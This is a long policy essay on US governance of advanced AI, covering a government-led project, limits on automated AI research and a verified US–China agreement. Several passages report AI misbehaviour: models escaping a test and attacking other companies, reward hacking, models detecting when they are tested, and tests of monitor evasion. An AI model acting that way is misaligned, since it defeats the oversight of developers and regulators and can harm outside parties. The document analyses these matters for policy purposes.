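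Participants estimated how likely a government-led project was to build and acquire the first AI that speeds up AI research tenfold, assuming someone in the US develops it by the end of 2035. With such a system, a research team could do in one week what would take ten weeks without any AI made after 2022. To count as leading, the government had to decide when development started and stopped, and get the finished model to use as it saw fit. Neither strict regulation nor seizing a model that a company had already finished would count.

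The workshop followed a procedure called IDEA, for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Participants first recorded their forecasts and reasons privately. They then saw everyone else's under pseudonyms, looked at historical data and discussed their disagreements. Each participant gave a final estimate, and the organisers averaged these estimates. Unlike some older methods, IDEA does not require the group to reach a consensus. Requiring one might have made the answer look more certain than it was.

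The average was 34%, with the forecasters at 28% and the policy experts at 40%. Participants also divided their estimates among five kinds of project:

| Kind of project | Average probability |
|---|---|
| The government coordinates two or more laboratories | 14% |
| One company works under a voluntary contract | 9% |
| One government laboratory does all the work | 4% |
| The government takes over a company's project midway | 4% |
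| The government compels one company to do the work | 3% |

Coordinating several laboratories ranked first partly because the government would not have to choose one over the others, and partly because the definition was so broad. If there was a project, participants estimated a 46% chance that the military or an intelligence agency would control it.

Each participant also gave a range that they were 90% sure would contain the answer of an ideal forecaster with all the available information. The average range was 11% to 61%. The group therefore thought a project was quite possible but less likely than not, and had little confidence in any exact number.

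Forecasters often start from a reference class, a set of past cases that resemble the one they are trying to predict. The organisers had sorted 35 American innovations into five classes and worked out what share of each the government had led:

| Reference class | Government-led |
|---|---|
| Megaprojects costing more than 0.1% of GDP | 78% |
| Ambitious goals in science and engineering | 63% |
| Technologies with both beneficial and harmful uses | 57% |
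| General-purpose technologies | 40% |
| Past AI breakthroughs | 23% |

Advanced AI fits all five classes, so the starting point depends heavily on which one a forecaster trusts most. The organisers' statistical tool gave 59% if all five counted equally, with a range from 21% to 88%. The classes are so small that reclassifying one project could move some of the shares by around ten points. Eight of the 11 participants said the data had led them to raise their forecasts, but most of the increases were small.

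Only 11 people took part, so one participant moving from 30% to 85% would raise the average by five points. The organisers had invited 26, and the other 15 might have answered differently. At the time, the Metaculus forecast for a similar question was only 13%.

A one in three chance hardly shows that a new Manhattan Project was "not feasible", though Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (2025) took the workshop as confirmation of this. The result also doesn't show that a project would be a good idea, because nobody asked the participants that. The column proposed a partnership like the one that sped up Covid vaccines, in which the government would set goals, coordinate computing power and provide security while companies did most of the research. That would keep several developers in business, though it would also keep them competing.

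### Would a national project have been safer?

Security is a good reason for the government to get involved. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a RAND finding that, without government help, companies may be unable to keep well-resourced states from stealing model weights. But intelligence agencies can vet a company's staff and protect its data centres without the government owning it. Government systems aren't necessarily safe either. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* reports that the head of the NSA confirmed Mythos needed only hours to get into nearly all of "our classified systems".

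In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, Ball argues that nationalisation would take away much of the country's advantage. Foreigners make up as much as half of the research staff at frontier companies, and a secret project might be unable to employ them. Foreign capital might also become harder to get. Taxpayers would have to pay hundreds of billions of dollars for data centres, and many Americans already dislike the private ones.

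The staffing problem is serious but could be solved. The original Manhattan Project employed foreigners, including Joseph Rotblat, who was still a Polish citizen. But vetting thousands of researchers would take time, and some might quit rather than work for the military. The Fable order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees, which supports Ball's doubts.

People disagree most about who should have the power. Aschenbrenner argues that courts, Congress and a military that refuses illegal orders have restrained American governments for centuries, whereas AI companies' special governance arrangements collapsed the first time anyone tested them. He wants Congress involved and suggests that the Senate confirm the government project's leaders.

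The nuclear comparison is less reassuring than Aschenbrenner suggests. War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* points out that an American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and that most Americans are uncomfortable with this. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* tentatively concludes that merging the companies would be bad because it would concentrate power, but considers the overall balance very unclear.

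A merger might remove a company's ability to refuse the government, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows. Anthropic refused to sign a contract unless the Pentagon promised not to use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, according to Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us* (2026). The Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which can force a company to accept government contracts (Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*). Whoever was right, Anthropic could refuse and go to court because it was an independent company, whereas in a national project the objection would have had to come from an employee.

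Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether to centralise AI development, but proposes ways to make a centralised project less dangerous. Congress would create a board of technical experts with the legal power to approve or reject each new training run. Staff could trigger an emergency pause, and a separate team would estimate the risk of catastrophe at every checkpoint. Urgent warnings would reach top leaders through a channel modelled on one that US intelligence agencies set up in 1959. In its first year, that channel cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

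The board is the most important of these ideas and probably the hardest to protect. Unless Congress made the board members very hard to dismiss, a president could remove them as soon as they voted to pause, much as the White House removed CAISI's director in April 2026.

A national project might also start a conflict with China. Eric Schmidt, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety warned in March 2025 that an American bid for exclusive control of superintelligence could provoke fierce Chinese retaliation, perhaps a cyberattack (Slashdot's *Eric Schmidt Argues Against a 'Manhattan Project for AGI'*). A merger would also give China an obvious target. Berg and Ho calculate that the chips for their largest training run would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average, and they assume all that power goes to one place.

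China could attack private data centres too, and the government would probably defend its own site better. Aschenbrenner also wants the US to share superintelligence's peaceful benefits with other countries and promise not to use it against them if they agree not to build their own. China would have to trust that promise after watching the US gather all its researchers and chips under military protection. A project like this is close to the AI Futures Project's Plan B, and its planners would face the same question of how the race ends.

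### Control without a project

Aschenbrenner considers a government project inevitable, which would make it pointless to ask whether to have one. Peter Wildeford, who taught the workshop's participants the basics of forecasting, thinks such a project is neither inevitable nor wise. In *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, Tabarrok (2024) notes that private companies developed and spread electricity, even though every tank and missile depends on it. Tabarrok's other examples include computing and the internet, which are weaker because the government paid for much of the early work on both.

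Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, expects the security agencies to take control of advanced AI one way or another. In the August 2026 essay *Locked Down*, Leicht argues that companies can only offer answers such as "there probably won't be all that many jailbreaks", which will never satisfy an intelligence official. The government also has the means to take over, because AI depends on large data centres and a few chip suppliers. Its control might last, because it could then use the best AI to watch everyone else's chips and software.

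Leicht therefore wants to divide the power before it becomes entrenched. Civilian agencies would share it with the intelligence services, Congress with the president, and outside organisations with the government. This is good advice even for people who doubt the prediction, because it would also limit abuse of the powers officials already have. The administration has mostly concentrated power instead. The Super Intelligence Force, under the director of national intelligence, reports directly to Trump and the White House chief of staff, according to Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move*.

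Some of the pressure for public ownership is about money. In June 2026 Trump said his team would "look into" giving the public a stake in AI companies, days after Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time 50% tax on the largest ones, payable in shares (Buntz, 2026, *Trump's AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder*). Gary Marcus objected that foreigners would trust a partly state-owned American company no more than Americans trust Huawei. Kalash (2026) argues in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* that nationalisation has already begun through public stakes, export controls and security vetoes.

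By the workshop's definition, the government has not done so. A shareholder does not necessarily decide when training starts or stops. The June directive cut off access to two finished models but gave the government neither control over their development nor its own copies. According to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, the Super Intelligence Force will not operate as a research laboratory. Aschenbrenner had expected a frightening demonstration, such as an AI hacking critical systems, to help convince Washington that it needed its own AI project. Mythos came close to that description, and the government responded with a voluntary testing scheme and an export order.

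The events of 2026 make government control of AI look more likely than it did in 2025, but they probably lower the chance that the government builds the first system of the kind the workshop described. Four of the 11 participants had warned that the government would be too slow if that system arrived within a few years. Suppose, hypothetically, that a government project has a 10% chance of building it first if it arrives by the end of 2028, and a 40% chance if it arrives later. Someone who thinks an early arrival is 30% likely would put the project's overall chance at 31%, close to the workshop's average, while someone who thinks it is 60% likely would put it at 22%.

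The task force has 120 days, until about February 2027, to report on the government's role in AI. The AI Futures Project expects AI to be able to take over AI research later that year. Even if the report recommended a national project, officials would have only months to pass the laws, vet the staff and merge the companies. They would be more likely to demand a copy of a model a company had already finished.

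## Should the government have limited the speed of AI research at home?

Without running AI research itself, the government could have limited how quickly private companies automated it. Such a limit would have been premature in 2024 or 2025, when there was little sign that AI was speeding up its own development and no agreed way to measure the effect. But the government should have used those years to prepare one, and it barely started. By late 2026, when the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were asking for limits, the government had neither the legal power to impose them nor the inspectors to check compliance.

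### Why intervene at this point?

Most rules for frontier AI take effect when a company releases a model, so a company that automated its research could go through several unreleased generations before officials tested any of them. Faster research would produce dangerous abilities sooner, and IFP warns that it could also leave people less able to check what the AI is doing. In IFP's scenario, where jumps in ability as large as Mythos come every week or even every day, defenders could not keep up, and a model with harmful tendencies might be in charge of designing its successor. The company might also gain a large advantage over everyone who had only its public models.

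A limit at this point would be fairly narrow. It could slow a few companies' internal use of their newest models without taking AI away from anyone who uses it to write software or design drugs.

### How large is the speed-up?

At the end of 2025, most experts did not expect AI to become good at hard programming problems soon. LEAP's fourth survey, which ran from November 20 to December 20, asked about these problems because a model that can solve them may be able to help improve AI. The median expert expected the best model to score 14% on the hardest part of LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. By the time the Forecasting Research Institute published the results in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already scored 33%. The forecast was much too low, although one reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems,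 so GPT-5.2 had solved five, and that earlier models had solved three between them.

Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its engineers were merging eight times as much code as they had in 2021–2025, although it acknowledged in *When AI builds itself* that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Anthropic also tests how much each new model can speed up some training code. The best result rose from about three times the original speed in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026, according to Tom's Hardware.

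Research speeds up less than code output does. Suppose coding takes up half of a project and AI does it eight times as fast. The project then takes 1/2 + 1/16 = 9/16 of its former time, so research goes about 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double the speed, because people would still have to choose experiments and wait for the results. Some of the extra code may also be worth little. In a July note, METR (2026) suggested that AI's code might be more than twice as wordy as a person's, or that researchers might be writing programs because it is fun. In a May review of Anthropic's risk report, METR (2026) had already found that the company had not adequately supported its conclusions about automated research, partly because a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk.

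METR then examined Anthropic much more closely. From August 12 to October 29, it studied the company's internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 key staff. METR published the results on November 5 as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

The central measurement comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. Scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall judgement was that the models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

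METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), but warned that this figure was very uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. AI was mostly assisting human researchers instead of working alone. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff who used the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, but METR gave these informal polls very little weight.

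There are good reasons to doubt the exact number. The index favours tasks with answers that are easy to check, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic, which had the right to redact the report, also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. As of August, Epoch AI had seen no recent acceleration in its own tests, though it could test only public models. A doubling could also come from something other than AI doing research. Epoch AI found that the best models began improving 90% faster in April 2024, at about the time developers turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

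Even so, the result surprised well-informed people. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt, who did so well in the contest to forecast 2025, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it investigated, and it was not confident in this conclusion. If the estimate of a twofold speed-up is roughly right, safety work that once had a year to keep up with the models now has about six months, which is a serious problem even if the loop never gets any faster.

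### What the employees asked for

The letter from frontier company employees appeared on July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test and attacked other companies. Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that the attack had shaken Sam Altman, who said it forced OpenAI to pause its own training. The programmer Simon Willison counted 1,324 signatures. Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed. Dean Ball, the critic of AI licensing, who by then worked at OpenAI, also signed (Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

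The signatories said the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", as Fortune quotes the letter, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build them. They did not ask for a pause. People who wanted to slow down next month could sign, and so could people who only wanted to be able to slow down in an emergency. That helps explain why so many signed, but the letter gave officials little to act on.

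IFP tried to turn the request into a policy. The government would first work out which kinds of automated research could cause severe harm and set a threshold for each. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move staff and computing power out of that research. The company could move them to safety, defences against hacking and disease, or serving customers and developing new uses for existing models. IFP did not think the evidence in August justified doing this yet, but it wanted CAISI to write guidelines so that officials would not have to invent them in a crisis.

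IFP also set five tests for any near-term government measure. It should target only work that could lead to serious and irreversible harm, and it should slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible. If research automation turns out to be harmless, the measure should have only small downsides or be useful for other reasons. It should not put cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage, or create powers that officials are likely to misuse. These tests are sensible, but they favour preparation, because a measure strong enough to slow a dangerous acceleration would probably have downsides too large to pass the third test.

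A compute budget is the crudest way to move resources away from research. The government might, for example, require each frontier company to use at least 80% of its computing power for customers and at most 20% for research. If a company now uses 60% for research, the rule would cut its research computing to a third of the current level. But if its total computing power grows fourfold a year, its research computing would return to that level in about nine and a half months (ln 3 / ln 4 = 0.79 years). Unless officials kept lowering the research share, the budget would cause only a one-time delay.

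The budget would also be hard to police, because reinforcement learning uses chips in much the same way as answering customers' questions. In this method, which produced the reasoning models, a developer has a model attempt huge numbers of tasks and rewards the attempts that succeed. A new company with few customers could hardly do any research under the budget.

### A waiting period for new models

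Amodei has proposed a more precise limit. In his essay of September 12, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he argued that "an extra year or two" before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger if companies used the time well. He asked frontier companies to let outside evaluators work inside them with roughly an employee's access, and to agree on common standards. Altman said he agreed that the industry needed to pace itself, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, but Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang did not.

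Amodei's second essay, on November 30, called for a law. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a company that trained a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next ones. A qualified agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, which keeps a chain reaction from getting out of control. Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

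The length of the wait limits how often researchers can use one generation of AI to help build the next. A 14-day wait allows this up to 26 times a year, a 60-day wait six times and a 90-day wait four times. Researchers could keep using the previous model in the meantime, so progress would continue, but the gains would compound less often. The longer waits might already have made a difference. METR found that Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. If the first was a big enough advance to trigger a 90-day wait, the company could not have used it for research until about October, when it was finishing the third.

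Companies could get around the rule by improving their models in many small steps, none of which counted as "much more capable", or by continually updating a single model. Congress could prevent this by requiring each new version to be compared with the last version that had completed the waiting period. The safety exemption would be harder to enforce, since a tool for finding mistakes in a model's reasoning may also help to train a better model. Someone inside the company would have to check what the staff were doing.

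Despite these problems, a waiting period does well on IFP's tests. It doesn't restrict public use of existing models, applies equally to every frontier company, and imposes little burden if big advances are rare.

Amodei also wants regulators to be able to block the training or use of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. He proposes no figures for these thresholds, but he has good reason to prefer them to limits on computing power, which can miss new models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed on December 4 that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train. That was the reporting threshold in Biden's 2023 order, so the order would have missed most of them.

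### Is perplexity a good speedometer?

OpenAI has suggested a different way to set thresholds. On November 30 Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, called for limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. The limits could rise as safety methods improved, and a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that the two men wanted to base the limits on perplexity and other tests. Pachocki had proposed this eight days earlier.

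Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every token that might come next. If it gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ, then:

perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*)

A model that always gives the right token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing at random among four options. Lower perplexity is better. Developers often report the logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss.

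Perplexity has an advantage over counting chips because it falls when a developer finds a more efficient way to train a model, even if the amount of computing stays the same. OpenAI already tracks it, and gave competitors useful information by publishing years of its results.

But it describes a model only after pretraining, the first stage, in which the model learns to predict text. Most of the later gains from reinforcement learning do not show up. In his December 4 reply, Kaplan compared the loss of several OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's capability index. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, gives these figures:

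| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A ban on models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was considerably more capable. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that, in OpenAI's own data, pretraining results changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A limit set just beyond GPT-4 in 2023 would therefore also have allowed nearly everything OpenAI released over those years.

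Perplexity is also easy to game. A developer facing such a limit would want its model to look less capable than it is, and could raise the model's perplexity by dividing text into longer tokens. Suppose a model gives the word "tomorrow" a probability of 1/16. If the word is a single token, the perplexity is 16. If the developer splits it into two tokens and the model gives each a probability of 1/4, the perplexity is 4, although the model predicts the word equally well in both cases.

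Regulators could fix that by scoring models per character. But a developer could still leave text like that in the test out of its training data, or do less pretraining and more reinforcement learning. Kaplan was most worried about extra reinforcement learning, because a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores instead of doing what people want. He also reported that Anthropic's larger recent models had behaved better in automated tests, with misalignment scores falling from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. A limit on pretraining might therefore push companies towards smaller, worse-behaved models. He admitted that comparing the scores is complicated, because models have become better at detecting when they are being tested.

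Pachocki had conceded some of these points, including that perplexity is hard to compare between companies, and OpenAI had always meant to use other tests as well. Kaplan would rather combine a capability index with direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, measurements of how much AI speeds up research, auditors inside the companies and a delay before internal use. A capability index has weaknesses too, since a company could make little effort to score well. Perplexity would probably work best as an alarm. A sudden improvement could prompt an inspection, but whether a company may continue should not depend on that alone.

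### Who would enforce a limit, and who would gain?

Events in the autumn of 2026 showed how weak voluntary restraint is. In September, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models for safety work. Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and put new frontier releases on hold. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic had said in June that it would slow down or pause only if its nearest rivals verifiably did the same, so even the companies most worried about a race were unwilling to fall far behind.

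The companies could agree to slow down together. In a September statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged them to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately. But rivals who agree to hold back their products may break antitrust law, and Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination would need government support. OpenAI's proposal relies on an agreement among companies and gives the government no particular role. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that the proposal does not explain where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. A law that applied to every frontier company would remove most of the disadvantage that careful companies face against domestic rivals, but the US could still lose some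 of its lead over China.

Any such law would need inspectors, because companies are unreliable judges of their own speed. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR compared Anthropic's public risk report from August with the company's private data and concluded that the public version understated the acceleration. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in METR's own report, arguing that the details could show others how to go faster. This is a fair reason to keep the details from the public, but not from a regulator. A law could require evaluators to send officials an unredacted report whether or not the company liked the findings.

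The regulator might also abuse its power. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, complained that Amodei wrote at length about aligning AI but not at all about aligning the officials who would control it. The Fable shutdown makes this complaint hard to dismiss. Officials would find it much harder to punish a company they dislike with a fixed waiting period than with a power to block training. That is a good reason to start with the waiting period and demand more evidence before adding the power to block training.

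Le Pogam also thinks rules for frontier companies let the incumbents "close the club". The effect would depend on the rule. Anthropic's June proposal for federal regulation covered only developers that trained very large models and either earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. A start-up would be exempt. A waiting period would probably set back the leading company most, because it has the best model to use for research. A fixed ceiling on capability is more likely to protect incumbents, since smaller companies could catch up with them but not overtake them.

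The companies' motives are mixed. Anthropic called for a slowdown while it was preparing to sell shares to the public and its models were improving at double their former rate. Each company also proposed the kind of limit it knew best. OpenAI chose a number it already tracked, and Anthropic chose a longer version of a wait it had already adopted. But both also accepted real delays, and OpenAI published data it had reason to keep secret. Officials can ask what a company would lose under the rule it proposes, and whether the rule would still work if that company tried to cheat, without having to decide whether its executives are sincere.

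Other critics think the proposals are far too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). A waiting period would only delay superintelligence and give people time to stop if a new model frightened them, so anyone who thinks no company can build it safely has little reason to be satisfied.

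### What Washington needed to start in 2024

The idea of a speed limit predates 2026. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that the world might agree to limit how much frontier AI could improve each year. By December 2024, if-then commitments offered a practical way to begin. Under these, a company promises certain safeguards if its models gain a certain ability. Holden Karnofsky defended them in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024). He accepted that the early versions would be vague and poorly justified, but argued that companies would learn faster by trying them and revising often than by waiting for the science to mature. He wanted policymakers to encourage this instead of choosing between detailed regulation and doing nothing.

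The government's testing institute could have drafted such a commitment for research automation in 2024 and tried it out with the companies while little depended on it. IFP was still asking for this in August 2026.

The government also needed a record of how fast research moved before AI began to help. METR could measure Anthropic's acceleration only because the company had kept comparable scores from earlier years. The government could have required every frontier developer to report confidentially its internal models' test scores and the other automation figures that IFP later asked companies to publish. Two years of those reports would now show whether OpenAI and Google had sped up as much as Anthropic. They would also have revealed the problem with the 10²⁶ threshold while there was time to change it.

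Congress's part would have taken the longest. In 2025 it could have exempted safety agreements between AI companies from antitrust law, given evaluators a right of access, and passed a waiting period that would take effect only after a trigger, such as an independent finding that a company's models were improving one and a half times as fast as in 2024. METR's central estimate would have met that condition in November 2026. If LEAP's experts had instead been right about how slowly AI would learn to program, the waiting period would probably never have taken effect, and the companies would have lost only the time they spent on paperwork.

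## Should the US have sought a verified agreement with China earlier?

A US waiting period would slow American companies but not Chinese ones, so many forecasters want the two countries to slow down together, under an agreement that each can verify. Neither government was ready to sign one in 2024 or 2025. But the US government should have started working out how to verify compliance, because that takes years and gets harder as the number of chips in the world grows.

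### What the two governments have agreed so far

Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to hold talks on AI, and their officials met in Geneva on May 14, 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, while the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their technology. They held no second round before Biden left office. In Lima in November 2024, the two presidents affirmed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. They conceded little, since neither had shown any wish to give that decision to a machine, and they agreed to no inspections.

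Trump and Xi went a little further at their Washington summit in September 2026. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), they set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. If the OpenAI models that broke out of their test in July had attacked a Chinese bank, Beijing might have mistaken the accident for a US government operation, and a quick call through such a channel could have cleared it up.

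Neither measure limits what anyone builds, and Trump didn't want a measure that did. Before the summit he wrote that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, while Xi spoke of keeping AI under human control (Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026)). Afterwards Trump told reporters that America was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). He thought the US led by at least a year and saw no reason to open its work to a rival. That lead is at least twice what Kokotajlo had estimated in August.

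### How Plan A would work

The most detailed proposal for a deal is *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in July 2026. The AI Futures Project calls it "the least bad plan we currently know of". In the story, an agreement between the US and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Alexander explains in *Introducing Plan A* that the story gives the US unusual foresight, but that other countries still act in their own interest and cheat when it benefits them.

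The two governments would first tell the few companies that design and make AI chips to supply new chips only to licensed customers, and both would send inspectors to the factories. They would also trace the chips already in use. Most of these are in data centres too big to hide, and sales records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC would help inspectors find the rest.

Marsh proposes that the US start, on its own, a registry of the location and owner of every AI chip above a certain power. American intelligence agencies could probably find most of the large data centres abroad by the heat they give off. At home, a section of the Defense Production Act might let officials demand the information from chip owners. If China later built its own registry, the two countries could compare them and investigate the differences.

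Once the governments had found nearly all the chips, they would have them moved to licensed data centres where each side's auditors could inspect the other's equipment. Alexander expects the monitoring technology to take a year or two to develop. Kokotajlo estimates that the first equipment would cost less than $10 billion and that each new data centre would cost 0.1–1% more (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*).

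Most of these data centres would go on serving customers. AI companies earn most of their money from inference, which means running a finished model to answer questions. If inspectors could prevent secret training only by unplugging the chips, the companies would fight any deal. Marsh therefore wants the government to develop an "inference-only" retrofit, equipment that would let a data centre run approved models but not train new ones.

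One way to do this is to slow the connections between chips. Suppose, in a simplified example, that several groups of chips are training a model with a trillion weights. After each step, the groups have to share corrections to all the weights, about two trillion bytes. If the connection carries a billion bytes a second, this takes more than half an hour, and 100,000 steps would take over six years. A page-long answer to a customer is a few thousand bytes, so the same limit would hardly delay it.

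Slow connections wouldn't be enough to prevent training, because developers can share model updates less often, and reinforcement learning uses chips in much the same way as serving customers does. Inspectors would have to check which models were running and where their outputs went. Marsh suggests testing the retrofit on small American data centres first, then requiring new ones to be ready for it. A deal would also need a few thousand vetted installers and auditors, who would take time to train.

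Research and training would continue in separate data centres, under a ceiling on how capable new models could be. From the early 2030s, the US and China would raise the ceiling together, at the same rate. Companies such as Anthropic and Alibaba would still build and sell the models. In the mid-2030s they would pause at systems about as capable as the best human experts, keep them in tightly guarded data centres, and use them for years of safety research. If that research had not succeeded by 2040, the pause could continue.

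The companies would have to publish what happened in the training data centres, including how they designed and trained each model, while customers' conversations would stay private. Kokotajlo argued on the Lawfare podcast that outside scientists could then spot dangerous methods, and voters could find out if a popular chatbot secretly favoured a candidate. Everyone could see if a regulator punished one company for something it let another do. He said publication would also help other countries catch up, so that no single government or company controlled all the best AI.

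Even on this slower path, output in the scenario grows by about 85% a year in 2032–33, and only 8% of Americans have paid work by 2036–37. Larsen and his colleagues acknowledge that mainstream economists expect growth to stay around 3%. Someone who agrees with the economists could still want the inspections, but would have less reason to think the deal's economic benefits would cover its costs.

### The chips that inspectors miss

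The team expects inspectors to find about 98.5% of existing chips, which means missing 150,000 of every 10 million. xAI's Colossus, one of the largest AI clusters of 2024, opened with 100,000 chips, so even a small hidden share could support a serious research project.

*Additional research for Plan A* gives a more detailed estimate. If China began diverting chips a year before the deal, it would end up with between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (80% confidence interval) before the US had clear proof. The median estimate was equivalent to about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, not accounting for the chance that someone finds them later.

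These figures assume that American officials enforce the rules competently, which their record on smuggling does not support. Epoch AI's central estimate of the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 is about 3% of ChinaTalk's figure for the whole world. Many of the smuggled chips are probably in large data centres that inspectors would find, but the US did not track them as they entered China.

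A member of the team, commenting on Zvi Mowshowitz's review, said a hidden project would have about thirty times less computing power than the leading companies had before the deal. Kokotajlo's rough guess is that a tenfold cut in computing power makes AI research three times slower, so a thirtyfold cut would make it about five times slower (3^log₁₀(30) ≈ 5.1). If a leading company was two years from superintelligence when the deal began, the hidden project would need about ten years. The team's own calculation gives somewhat more than a decade. The team puts the chance that a hidden project matches the best human experts before 2040, without anyone finding it, at about 10%.

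Several things could shorten the decade. New algorithms are the most worrying, because a secret project can copy a published method but can't copy chips. Plan A therefore tries to hold back algorithms while letting the number of legal chips grow. A secret project might also steal a model's weights, or use legal models for its research without the monitors noticing. Eventually, ordinary progress could let a university's computers train a dangerous system, and tracking large data centres would no longer be enough.

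The starting date matters too. In the scenario, the deal begins about a year before AI can do all of a leading company's programming. If the deal began after that point, a hidden project could start with AI that was already speeding up research and would have much less left to do.

### What the delay has cost

Marsh argues that every year without a deal makes one harder to verify, because there are more chips to find and China makes more of them itself. If the world has 20 million H100-equivalents now and the number doubles every year, inspectors who always miss 1.5% would miss 300,000 today and 2.4 million in three years. They can check Nvidia's chips against records from American and Taiwanese companies, but they would depend on Chinese records for chips that Huawei designed and a Chinese factory made. Huawei still makes only a small fraction as much computing power as Nvidia, so the dependence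 on Chinese records is manageable for now.

The one advantage of waiting is that politicians may become more willing to act as AI affects more people's lives. *Additional research for Plan A* concedes this but still favours starting as soon as possible. The team therefore mostly regrets the lack of preparation. Few people in either government took superintelligence seriously in 2024, and a president who proposed joint control of the world's chips then would probably have failed.

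The US could have done the technical work without China's agreement. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, concluded that early research and policy changes could make later agreements easier by reducing their cost and the security concerns they raise. In 2024 the US could have started a chip registry and paid for inference-only retrofits. A few billion dollars for this work would have been very little compared with what technology companies were already investing in AI. The registry would also have helped officials find smuggled chips, even without an agreement.

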